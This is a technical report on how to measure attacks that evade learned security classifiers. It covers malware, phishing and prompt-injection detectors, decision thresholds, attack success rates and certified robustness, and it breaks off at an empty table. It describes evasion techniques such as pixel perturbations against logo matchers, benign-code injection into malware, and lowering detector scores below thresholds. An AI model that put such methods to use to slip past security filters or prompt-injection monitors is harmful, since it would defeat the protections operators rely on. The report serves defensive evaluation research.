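# Measuring evasion of learned security classifiers: success criteria, decision thresholds and step curves

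## How a security classifier turns a score into a decision

A learned security classifier is a program that separates malicious inputs from benign ones using patterns learned from labelled examples. The inputs may be executable files, web pages, shell commands or text. Older tools rely on signatures, which describe threats that analysts already know. Some recent classifiers screen text for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or database record, hoping that an AI system that reads the text will follow them.

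A security classifier usually decides in two steps. It gives the input a numerical score, then compares that score with a fixed decision threshold, τ. In this report, a higher score means more suspicion unless stated otherwise, and the classifier flags any input whose score reaches τ. The operator chooses what happens next, such as deleting the input, showing a warning page or opening a ticket for an analyst. The model and the threshold can change independently. Changing only the threshold changes which malware the classifier catches, which false alarms it raises and what score an attacker must stay below to evade it.

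### Two designs

The simpler design scores each input by itself. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a typical malware classifier of this kind from a dataset of more than 3.2 million files, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. Their software turns each file into a list of up to 2,568 numbers that record how often each byte value occurs, which telling strings the file contains, what its headers contain and what its digital signature looks like. A method called LightGBM then computes the score by adding up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained on files from 52 weeks and tested on files from the following 12 weeks. The order matters because malware changes over time, and a random split would have put files from the test period into the training data.

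The other design scores how closely a page or its logo matches a stored picture. A reference-based phishing detector keeps a list of brands that phishers often imitate, with pictures of their logos or pages and the web domains they own. A page that looks like a bank's but sits on a domain the bank does not own is very probably a fake. *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors* (Roh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in a current system, DynaPhish. One neural network finds the logo in a screenshot, and others convert it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. The system then computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and the stored ones (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction). If a stored logo matches closely enough, the system checks the page's domain against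 the brand's and reports phishing if they don't match. *VisualPhishNet* (Abdelnabi, Krombholz and Fritz, 2019) skipped the logo step and compared whole screenshots with 9,363 stored ones from 155 trusted websites.

Against both designs, the evader tries to get the score below τ with an input that still does its job. Malware must still run, and a phishing page must still convince a customer. Roh and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who must use a logo nearly identical to the real one and wants to lower the computed similarity without changing how the logo looks to people.

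Face recognition relies on the same kind of matching, and VisualPhishNet took its training method from a face-verification system. But an impersonator at a face-recognition gate needs a similarity score above the threshold, so a stricter threshold makes impersonation harder. In a phishing detector, requiring a closer match helps the attacker, who needs a score below the threshold. Someone who only wants a camera not to recognise them is in the phisher's position. Results on impersonation therefore can't be applied to evasion without reversing the effect of the threshold.

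Classifiers also differ in whether a high or a low score leads to a flag. VisualPhishNet measures distance, so a small value means a close match and leads to a flag. Papers can even differ on the same detector. *PIShield* (2025), which compares several prompt-injection detectors, treats an input as an attack when its score from PromptGuard, a popular lightweight detector, is below the threshold. *PromptShield* (2025) also tests PromptGuard but counts scores above the threshold as attacks. Presumably *PIShield* uses the probability of "benign" and *PromptShield* uses the probability of "injection". Either convention works, but copying a threshold from one paper into the other would reverse the decisions.

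### Error rates and the ROC curve

Two rates describe what a given threshold does. The true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. If $s(x)$ is the score of input $x$,

$$\mathrm{TPR}(\tau)=P\big(s(x)\ge\tau \mid x \text{ malicious}\big),\qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\tau)=P\big(s(x)\ge\tau \mid x \text{ benign}\big).$$

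The miss rate is one minus the TPR. Raising the threshold τ can lower the TPR and the false positive rate but never raise them, and lowering τ does the opposite, so changing τ to reduce one kind of error may increase the other.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every threshold τ. As τ falls, the curve runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random malicious input scores above a random benign one. Random guessing traces the diagonal and gives an AUROC of 0.5, while perfect ranking gives 1. An operating point is the point on the curve for the threshold in use, and practitioners usually name it by its FPR.

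Joyce and colleagues' malware classifier has an AUROC of 0.9949, so in about five of every thousand pairs of one malicious and one benign file, the benign file gets the higher score. At a 1% FPR, its TPR is 94.48%. On their test set of 303,000 malicious and 303,000 benign files, that means roughly 16,700 misses and 3,000 false alarms. The AUROC makes the classifier look better than these error counts do, partly because it averages over thresholds that nobody would deploy.

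These rates also depend on how files were labeled as malicious or benign. Joyce and colleagues called a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it and benign if none did on a later scan. They discarded the files in between, so the error rates leave out many of the files that antivirus products disagree about.

### Where the threshold comes from

Operators usually set the threshold τ using only benign data. An operator who wants a 1% FPR collects, say, 10,000 benign files, scores them all, and puts τ at the 99th percentile, the value that 100 of the files reach or exceed. This threshold also determines the TPR, which the operator doesn't choose separately. Using only benign data is convenient because benign software is easier to collect than future malware, but the 1% FPR holds only for benign inputs that resemble the sample.

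It also holds only approximately. At a 0.1% FPR, only ten of the same 10,000 files score above the threshold, and with so few, the true rate can easily be a third higher or lower by chance alone. Joyce and colleagues therefore say that work at very low false-positive rates needs large evaluation sets, which some fields do not have. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors for AI agents, reports the TPR at a 1% FPR. One of its test sets contains 585 benign tool outputs (the text that a program returns to the agent), so the threshold there depends on just five or six of them.

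The choice of benign data for setting τ also matters. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and list tuning thresholds on test data among ten common errors. They recommend using a separate validation set. A researcher who reads τ off the test set's own ROC curve gets exactly the target FPR, but an operator has to fix τ beforehand on other data and may end up at a different point on the curve. *Passing the Test You Trained On* chooses its threshold on the same benign set it uses for evaluation, and concedes that this favours the detectors. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, come closer to practice by setting thresholds at 0.5%, 1% and 2% FPR on benign files from an earlier period's test set and applying them to malware from later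 months.

Another option is to set τ where the two error rates are equal. Abdelnabi and colleagues found this value, about 8, by fitting bell curves to the distances of phishing pages and of legitimate pages in a validation set. On the test pages, it gave a TPR of about 93% and an FPR of about 4%. At that FPR, someone who opens fifty unlisted pages a day would get about two false warnings daily.

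Many detectors come with a default threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to no particular FPR. On the data of *PromptShield*, PromptGuard at its default threshold flagged 22.8% of the injections and 2.9% of the benign inputs. Raising the threshold until the FPR was at most 1% cut the TPR to 12.8%. PromptGuard's developers had reported a TPR of 71% at the same 1% FPR on their own data, so the TPR depends on the inputs at least as much as on the operating point.

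### Why operators want so few false alarms

Even a 1% FPR can produce many false positives when there are many benign inputs. Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files a day, 1,000 of them malicious, and its classifier flags 90% of the malicious ones.

| | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Benign files flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| All alarms | 10,890 | 1,899 |
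| Share of alarms that are real | about 8% | about 47% |

If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take more than a hundred analysts at the FPR in the left column and about twenty at the FPR in the right column. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the company would need an FPR of about 0.01%. The table holds the TPR at 90% for illustration, but in practice raising the threshold also reduces detections. PromptGuard lost 44% of its detections when its FPR was lowered from 2.9% to 1%.

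The general formula, with $\pi$ for the share of inputs that are malicious, is

$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies the argument to systems that search computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions that touch ten records each. Even a detector with a TPR of 100% would need an FPR of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 0.1%, only about one alarm in fifty would be real. Lowering the TPR from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect. At an FPR of 0.001%, it reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

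Axelsson's second point was about how security staff respond to false alarms. He knew of no experiments with them, but studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested to him that most operators would stop trusting an alarm long before half of its signals were false. By that standard, even the results in the right-hand column of the table are poor.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), however, recommends accepting more false positives, which analysts then review, rather than risking a missed attack. The paper deals with attackers who misuse programs already installed on a machine. It makes this recommendation despite reporting far more false positives than expected and warning that they can obscure the true positives. The advice seems reasonable where a missed attack would be very damaging and analysts are available.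 It does not suit a detector that blocks files or web pages automatically, because each false alarm stops somebody's legitimate work and no analyst is there to review it.

Researchers have not settled how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that two decades after Axelsson, the field still had no clear idea of what counts as low. Figures range from Axelsson's 0.001%, through the "below 0.1%" that Joyce and colleagues consider necessary for many malware tasks, to the 0.5% to 2% that Li and colleagues call typical operating points. They differ partly because they count different units. An AI agent that reads ten tool outputs per task, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, will have at least one false alarm in almost 10% of its tasks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore reports both the rate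 per output and the share of clean tasks with at least one flag.

Operators are under pressure to set a high threshold τ to spare analysts false alarms, but a higher τ also reduces how far an evader must lower a malicious file's score. A file that scores 0.97 has to drop by about 0.47 to evade detection if τ is 0.5, but by only about 0.02 if τ is 0.95.

### The vocabulary of attacks

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its architecture and parameters, and can calculate which small change to an input will lower the input's score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be the score or just the verdict. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for instance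 of the architecture but not the parameters. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a test of the worst case. Arp and colleagues recommend white-box tests where possible, following the cryptographic principle that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design.

Any attack also has a budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change and how many attempts they may make. A success rate means little without it, since an attacker with no limit could always evade detection by replacing the malicious file with a harmless one. Li and colleagues set a different budget for each of their two attacks. Their white-box attack works on an image made from the file, may change each pixel by at most 2/255 or 8/255 of the full brightness range, and takes 20 steps. Their black-box attack edits the program itself, may enlarge it by at most 5%, and runs for up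 to six rounds of 40 trials.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate evading inputs, label them as malicious, and train the classifier on them, usually over many rounds. NIST considers it among the most promising defences but notes that it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. For a detector with a fixed FPR, that loss appears as a lower TPR. Retraining also changes the scores of benign inputs, so the operator has to set τ again from benign data before comparing the new classifier with the old one.

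## Formal definitions of a successful evasion

Most studies count an evasion as successful when the classifier flagged the original input but gives a permitted alteration of it a score below the threshold. With $A(x)$ for the set of alterations of $x$ that the test permits, $x'$ is a successful evasion of $x$ if

$$s(x)\ge\tau,\qquad x'\in A(x),\qquad s(x')<\tau.$$

The condition $s(x)\ge\tau$ excludes inputs that the classifier already missed, since the attacker did not need to change them. The condition $x'\in A(x)$ limits the attacker to permitted changes.

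*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) uses the same set to define robustness. A classifier is robust on $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and gives every member of $A(x)$ the same label, so one successful evasion disproves robustness on that input. The definition requires a correct label because a classifier that always gives the same answer would otherwise count as robust on every input. For example, a detector with τ so low that it flags everything would resist all attacks but be useless.

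The contents of $A(x)$ depend on what the attacker controls. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They let the attacker add objects to a file but not remove any, because removal tends to corrupt the file. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) lets the attacker choose the ports and sizes of outgoing packets but not the server's replies. *PhantomCall* (2026) is an attack that adds dummy functions to Windows malware, and the altered program must behave like the original. Checking this requires a separate test, because a low score doesn't show that the program still runs.

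### Why the threshold counts

The criterion follows from how these systems act on scores. If τ is 0.5 and an attacker lowers a file's score from 0.97 to 0.51, an antivirus product still blocks the file, but a further drop to 0.49 gets it through.

The criterion is also easy to check, because a program can score thousands of altered files and compare each score with τ without anyone having to judge whether an attack was good enough. Two laboratories with the same classifier, threshold and files will get the same count.

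When a system has more than one threshold, the attacker has to change the decision of the whole system. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) tests Android malware detectors that include a second model for recognising manipulated apps. If the main model calls an app benign but the second model's score is above its own threshold, the system holds the app back for analysis or treats it as malicious, so fooling the main model is not enough.

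Reporting the scores as well is useful for several reasons. A black-box attacker who sees scores can use small drops to decide what to try next, which is how the search in *PhantomCall* works. If analysts sort alarms by score, a drop from 0.97 to 0.51 could push a real attack to the bottom of the queue. Operators also change τ, and one who uses τ = 0.3 can learn little from a count of evasions at τ = 0.5 but could calculate the count at 0.3 from the attacked scores.

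The score drop, $s(x)-s(x')$, measures how much the attack lowered the score, whether or not it succeeded. The margin, $\tau-s(x')$, measures how far below the threshold a successful evasion ended up, which is also how far the operator would have to lower τ to catch it. Neither number can be compared across classifiers, because the scale of a score is arbitrary. Squaring all the scores and τ leaves every decision unchanged, but it turns a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 into a drop from 0.81 to 0.36.

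Expressing the margin as additional false alarms avoids this problem. Suppose τ = 0.5 gives an FPR of 1%, an evading file scores 0.45, and 1.2% of benign files score 0.45 or more. The operator can catch the file by lowering τ to 0.45, which raises the FPR by 0.2 percentage points. At a company that scans a million files a day, that adds about 2,000 false alarms daily. If the evading file scored 0.05 instead, catching it might mean flagging half of all benign software.

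### Smallest change or lowest score

An attacker can look for the cheapest alteration that crosses τ, or for the lowest score that a fixed budget will buy. The first search is the minimum-change problem,

$$c^*(x,\tau)=\min_{x'\in A(x)}c(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x')<\tau,$$

where $c(x',x)$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$, such as the number of words changed in a spam email. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, average this minimum over malicious inputs and call the result the hardness of evasion. They use it when choosing which features a classifier should look at. A spam filter that checks a smaller set of words may be just as accurate on ordinary email, but a spammer may need to change fewer words to evade it.

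The lowest-score problem fixes a budget $b$ instead:

$$v^*(x,b)=\min_{x'\in A(x)}s(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x',x)\le b.$$

Biggio and colleagues chose this version. They grant that an attacker strictly needs only to cross the threshold, but argue that the operator can easily catch a sample that barely crosses it by adjusting τ slightly, so a sensible attacker would aim for as low a score as possible. "Easily" may be too strong, because the adjustment also causes some false alarms. Still, an attacker who doesn't know the current value of τ, or how it might change, has good reason to want a low score.

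*PhantomCall* combines the two problems in its formal statement, which minimises the score over alterations that preserve the program's behaviour and score below τ. Whenever evasion is possible, the lowest-scoring behaviour-preserving alteration is already below τ, so the threshold condition only separates successful attacks from failed ones.

If both searches were perfect, they would give the same answer for any pair of budget and threshold. An attacker can cross τ at a cost of at most $b$ exactly when the lowest score within that budget is below τ:

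$$c^*(x,\tau)\le b\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v^*(x,b)<\tau.$$

A minimum-change search uses one threshold, and its result shows which budgets are large enough to evade it. If the search instead looks for the lowest score within one budget, its result applies to every threshold, because the alteration with the lowest score is the best one against all of them.

Biggio and colleagues repeated their attack at a range of budgets and plotted the miss rate against the budget. They had 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, and their classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. The attacker could add between 0 and 50 keywords, and the researchers held the FPR at 0.5%. Such a curve starts at the ordinary miss rate and rises with the budget, more slowly for a more secure classifier. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted keyword counts, 5 to 10 extra keywords were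 almost always enough to evade it. The exact heights of the curves should be read with some caution because each test set held about 250 benign files, so an FPR of 0.5% corresponds to one or two of them, although the researchers averaged over five random splits.

Neural networks looked much harder to evade in the same experiment, largely because of a weakness in the attack. The search moves in whatever direction lowers the score fastest, but the networks' scores were almost flat around many malicious files, so the search often stopped after a few steps. With an added term that pulled the search towards known benign files, the attack evaded the networks much more often. Curves from real attacks therefore give only a lower bound on the miss rate that a better attacker could cause.

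The limit on how many features an attack may change can matter as much as the choice of attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked PAD-SMA, a defence that had kept its accuracy above 83% against 15 earlier attacks that had no limit on changes. Their attack succeeded for 36% of the malware with fewer than ten changed features, 90% with up to 50, and 95% with no limit.

### Miss rate and attack success rate

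Suppose an attacker has produced one altered version $x'_i$ of each of $n$ malicious inputs. The classifier misses exactly those that score below τ, so the miss rate under attack is

$$M'(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i: s(x'_i)<\tau\}.$$

For a fixed set of attacked inputs, the miss rate at threshold τ is the share of inputs that score below τ. Anyone with the scores can compute it for every threshold without running another attack.

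The attack success rate (ASR) usually counts only the inputs that the classifier flagged before the attack:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge\tau \text{ and } s(x'_i)<\tau\}}{\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge\tau\}}.$$

Here τ affects the denominator too. Take ten malicious inputs with these scores:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
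| Attacked score | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The clean scores add up to 7.55 and the attacked scores to 4.45, so the mean drop is 0.31. The rates depend on where the operator has put τ:

| | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Flagged before, missed after | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| ASR | 2/10 (20%) | 4/9 (44%) | 6/6 (100%) |
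| Miss rate before the attack | 0/10 | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Miss rate after the attack | 2/10 | 5/10 | 10/10 |
| Mean score drop | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The same attack on the same classifier thus has a success rate of 20% or 100%, depending only on τ. At τ = 0.8, the classifier misses all ten inputs after the attack, but it already missed four of them before the attack, and the ASR excludes those four.

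If the attack never turns a missed input into a flagged one, the two rates are linked by

$$M'(\tau)=M(\tau)+\big(1-M(\tau)\big)\,\mathrm{ASR}(\tau),$$

where $M(\tau)$ is the miss rate before the attack. At τ = 0.5 this gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5, as in the table. A paper that reports the ASR without the miss rate before the attack leaves its readers unable to work out how much malware gets through.

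The ASR can fall when the classifier gets worse. At τ = 0.40, the classifier flags all ten clean inputs and misses four after the attack, so the ASR is 4/10. At τ = 0.42, it misses input 10 even without an attack. That input drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the ASR falls to 3/9. The miss rate after the attack is 4/10 at both thresholds, so the apparent gain in robustness comes entirely from failing to detect the clean version of input 10.

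With few inputs, a small change in one score can also shift the ASR noticeably. Input 8 has an attacked score of exactly 0.50, so the classifier still flags it at τ = 0.5, but the ASR would have been 5/9 if it had scored 0.49. Calzavara and colleagues raise a similar concern about robustness. They construct two test sets that represent the same population equally well, but the same classifier has a robustness of 0.7 on the first and 0.4 on the second, because more of the second set happens to lie near the decision boundary. Their proposed measure, resilience, also requires that no attack can change the classifier's answer on unsampled inputs close to each test input.

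Published success rates also differ in how they count repeated runs. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) ran each attack on a malware detector five times per file and counted a success if any run evaded detection. If each run had an independent 20% chance of evading, this rule would give an ASR of 67%. In *PhantomCall*, the best version of the attack had an ASR of 85% to 100% across three detectors and two thresholds, set at 0.1% and 1% FPR. The range was almost the same, 84.5% to 100%, for files that had originally scored at least 0.95. Reporting this range separately helps rule out that the high ASR came mostly from files already close to the threshold.

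Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, avoid the changing denominator by dividing by all the attacked malware, including files that the detector missed from the start. They plot the detection rate against the number of bytes the attacker changed and summarise each detector by the area under its curve. This seems the better choice for comparing defences with different thresholds, since each defence is evaluated on the same files. The ASR is still useful for describing what an attack adds to the detector's existing misses.

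### Attacks that stop at the threshold

Many attack programs stop as soon as the classifier's decision changes. This saves time, but it leaves the successful files with scores just below τ, and those scores depend more on the stopping rule than on the classifier. The files would also evade at any higher τ. At a lower, stricter τ, the classifier would catch nearly all of them and look very robust, even though the attack stopped before lowering their scores further.

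In the ten-input example, suppose the attack had stopped at a score of 0.49 on each of the four files that evade at τ = 0.5. Testing the saved files at τ = 0.45 would give an ASR of 0/9, whereas the attack that kept going has an ASR of 3/9 at that threshold.

Huang and colleagues let three of their attacks stop early. One of them, GAMMA, adds pieces of benign programs to a malicious file, and on one dataset it evaded an unprotected neural network 99% of the time. This is good evidence about the threshold they used, but to learn what happens at a lower τ, a researcher would have to rerun the attack with the new threshold as the target, or let it use its whole budget to lower the score.

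### Certified robustness

A failed attack doesn't show that a classifier is safe, since a better attack may succeed. Certified robustness requires a proof that no alteration of an input within a stated budget can move the input's score across τ. The largest budget for which the proof holds is the input's certified radius.

Huang and colleagues certify malware detectors against inserted, deleted and substituted bytes. They use a form of randomised smoothing, which replaces a single verdict on a file with a vote over many randomly altered copies. They delete each byte of each copy with probability $p$, for instance 99.5%, and classify the remaining bytes with an ordinary neural network. The smoothed score $s(x)$ is the share of copies labelled malicious, and the detector flags the file if this share reaches τ. A majority vote corresponds to τ = 0.5.

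The proof limits how far an attacker can lower the smoothed score. Suppose the attacker substitutes $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the damaged copy is one that the original file could equally have produced. The attacker can affect only the remaining copies, so the score can fall by at most $1-p^r$. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions. The detector must therefore still flag the file as long as $s(x)-(1-p^r)\ge\tau$, which gives a certified radius of

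$$r^*(x,\tau)=\left\lfloor\frac{\log\big(1+\tau-s(x)\big)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

The limit on the score drop doesn't depend on the threshold τ, which only determines how far the score can fall before the file is no longer flagged. With $p$ = 0.995 and a file whose every copy is classified as malicious, so that $s(x)=1$, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.05 increases the radius from 138 bytes to 597. For a benign file with a score of 0, the same change shrinks the radius from 138 bytes to 10. Most operators would accept this trade, because attackers seldom want the detector to flag a benign file.

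The detector can only estimate the score from a sample of copies, so the researchers issue certificates that hold with 95% probability. Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.05 raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to 578 and cut it for benign files from 137 to 10. Lowering τ alone would also have caused more false alarms, so the researchers made the underlying network less likely to call a copy malicious. This kept the FPR at 0.5%, and the miss rate stayed at about 7%. However, they tuned the FPR on the test set, which Arp and colleagues warn against.

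Lowering τ further, to 0.005, allowed a radius of up to 1,057 bytes, but the median for malicious files fell back to 506 bytes. Presumably the stricter network no longer classified nearly every copy of a malicious file as malicious.

The threshold plays the same part when the random damage is Gaussian noise added to an image. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the radius as

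$$r(x,\tau)=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(s(x))-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma$ = 1 and a score of 0.99, the radius is 2.33 at τ = 0.5 and 6.24 at τ = 0.000046. They use the second threshold for a filter that looks for unsafe combinations of images and text. At that setting, the filter flags an input if just one noisy copy in about 22,000 looks unsafe, so it is practical only if noise almost never makes a harmless input look unsafe. The researchers checked that noise alone did not produce unsafe verdicts, but confirming so low a rate takes a great many copies. Even 10,000 copies without an unsafe verdict would be compatible with a true rate of 0.0003, more than six times the threshold.

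Certificates have denominators of their own. Delattre and colleagues report an average certified image radius of 3.76 when the attacker may also append one token of text (a word or part of a word). This average covers 100 of their 400 examples, those for which at least one of the methods they compared could certify something. Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that the detector was right, and provably stays right under that many edits, on 91% of all test files, benign ones included. For evasion, the more relevant figure is the certified TPR, the share of malicious files that the detector flags and provably keeps flagging. At a given τ and budget,

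$$\text{miss rate found by an attack}\;\le\;\text{worst possible miss rate}\;\le\;1-\text{certified TPR}.$$

The true value therefore lies between the bounds given by an attack and a certificate, provided that both use the same files. An attack success rate (ASR) can't replace the miss rate on the left, because it excludes the files that the detector missed before the attack.

For malware the bracket is often wide, because the certified radii are small. Two of the attacks that Huang and colleagues tested change a median of 17 and 58 bytes in a file's header, which is few enough for the certificates to cover. Others change between 17 kilobytes and 2.1 megabytes. On one dataset GAMMA, the attack that changes the most bytes, evaded the smoothed detector on every file and the unprotected network on 76% of files.

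Ponte and colleagues also found that smoothing could make detection worse against large injections. One network had a normalised area under its detection curve of 0.79, while its certifiable versions had between 0.45 and 0.62. The researchers suspect that the injected benign code fills many of the fragments that vote. But the plain network had an advantage because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, which leaves out much of the injected material. The researchers also kept the certifiable detectors at a majority vote instead of tuning them to a 1% FPR like the others, because they thought changing the output might interfere with the certificates. That precaution was unnecessary for Huang and colleagues' method, because its proof holds for any τ.

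Some later methods certify robustness to changes in features instead of bytes. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) blanks out groups of features in 50 copies of a file's description and takes a majority vote. One edit to a program can alter many features, so a radius measured in features doesn't translate directly into a number of edits. Li adds noise only to the features that a remote attacker controls. The detector abstains when the vote is too close, and on one dataset this method cut abstentions from 68% to 8% of inputs. Much of the benefit came from using the same kind of noise in training and certification. Compared with a detector trained with noise on every feature, certified accuracy on that dataset was 4 to 19 percentage points higher.

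A certificate can also hold for every value of τ. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) characterises robust detectors as a preprocessing step followed by a monotonically increasing function. Suppose an attacker can only add features, as in the PDF experiments, and the score never falls when a feature is added. Then $s(x')\ge s(x)$ for every permitted alteration, so a file that reached τ before the attack still reaches it afterwards, however much the attacker adds. This guarantee depends on knowing what attackers can do, which is difficult. The paper's own system, ERDALT, learns this from examples of attacks, so its robustness is empirical, and an attacker who finds a new kind of change may still evade it.

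## Experiments on detectors that compare an input with known references

A reference-based detector flags an input because it closely resembles something on a list. With $f(x)$ for the embedding of an input and $r_1,\dots,r_N$ for the stored references, its score is the highest similarity to any of them:

$$s(x)=\max_{i}\,\cos\big(f(x),f(r_i)\big).$$

The detector reports a match if $s(x)\ge\tau$. The phishing detector that Roh and colleagues attacked has 3,061 reference logos and a threshold of 0.87, which corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees between two embeddings. If no reference is within that angle, the detector reports no brand.

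To get past the logo-matching stage, a phisher needs a similarity below τ for every reference on the list. Matching the wrong brand is not enough, whereas an attacker succeeds against an ordinary image classifier by making a wrong class win, because that classifier always picks one of its classes. If an altered PayPal logo matches the stored DHL logo with a similarity of 0.90, the detector finds that DHL doesn't own the page's domain and still reports phishing. The right brand can remain the closest one when the phisher succeeds. A drop from 0.95 to 0.86 may leave the ranking of brands unchanged, but the logo no longer matches any reference.

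### The attack on the logo matcher

DynaPhish uses an earlier detector, PhishIntention, to match logos. Roh and colleagues ran a white-box attack on it with 29,496 phishing pages, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels over 150 steps. The attack lowered the sum of a logo's similarities to all 3,061 reference logos, but the match depends on the highest similarity. Lowering the sum pushes a logo away from the average reference, not specifically from the brand it imitates, so a better-targeted attack might evade detection more often.

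PhishIntention compares each logo with the references twice, the second time after adjusting its resolution to theirs.

| | Flagged in first comparison | Flagged after second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (29,496 pages) | 26,436 (TPR 0.90) | 25,753 (TPR 0.87) |
| Attack (28,856 pages) | 670 (TPR 0.02) | 3,486 (TPR 0.12) |

Under attack, the second comparison caught 2,816 more pages, perhaps because resizing removes some of the fine changes. Without an attack, it caught 683 fewer. The paper describes it as a second chance for logos that failed the first comparison, but a second chance can only add matches, so the second result seems to replace the first.

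The rows also cover different pages. The attack row leaves out 640 pages on which the detector found no logo. Of the remaining 28,856, the detector missed 3,103 before the attack. Roh and colleagues report an attack success rate of 87.9%, which is all 25,370 misses divided by 28,856. If the pages missed before the attack stay missed, the rate among pages flagged before the attack is 22,267/25,753, or 86.5%.

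Elsewhere the paper gives 98.5% for what appears to be the same attack, dividing the same 25,370 misses by 25,753. Both figures can be right only if the detector flagged, under attack, all 3,103 pages that it had missed without the attack. More likely, the 98.5% divides the misses from one set of pages by the size of another.

One proposed defence is to blur the attacked logos slightly, which cut the misses from 98.5% to 27.1%. But Roh and colleagues blurred logos they had already attacked, and an attacker who expected the blur could look for changes that survive it. DynaPhish searches the web for brands missing from its list, but this helped little, raising the number of flagged pages from 3,486 to 4,553. One reason is that the search can find the wrong logo, as when a search for a small bank returned the logo of a large company running an event with the bank.

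All these results use τ = 0.87, the value in the original study, which makes the comparison with that study fair. However, the paper gives only counts, so readers can't tell whether the attacked logos scored 0.86 or 0.30, or how many false alarms a τ low enough to catch them would cause.

### Attacks on the other stages and on the whole detector

The matcher can only compare logos found by an earlier stage, an object detector that marks the logos, buttons and input fields in a screenshot. Roh and colleagues attacked this detector on 901 screenshots and counted a success only when it found no objects at all. The success rate was 47.6% after 100 steps, 82.0% after 200, 94.8% after 400, 94.6% after 600 (two fewer screenshots) and 95.6% after 800. Changing the matcher's τ would not have stopped this attack, because there was no logo left to compare.

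A third stage decides whether a page asks for login details. After an attack of 30 steps, it failed to recognise 84.1% of login pages. This stage relies heavily on where the marked objects are. It still reported a login page when given a blank page with only the outlines of the boxes. Hiding the objects therefore also defeats it, since it missed 9,975 of 10,000 login pages when no objects were detected.

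Roh and colleagues then attacked the whole detector. Because the phishing sites were already offline, the researchers worked from screenshots and left out two checks that need a live site: following links to a login page, and testing whether the site accepts made-up passwords. They assumed these checks would never fail, so their estimates of evasion should be conservative.

One attack hides all objects. Another, the "triple jump", leaves the logo detectable but attacks the matcher and the login stage together. A third, a black-box attack, covers part of the logo with a white rectangle at a random position. The paper counts every missed page as a success, including pages missed before the attack. The last column below excludes those earlier misses, assuming that they are still missed under attack.

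| Attack | Pages | Missed before | Missed after | Share missed after | ASR among pages flagged before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
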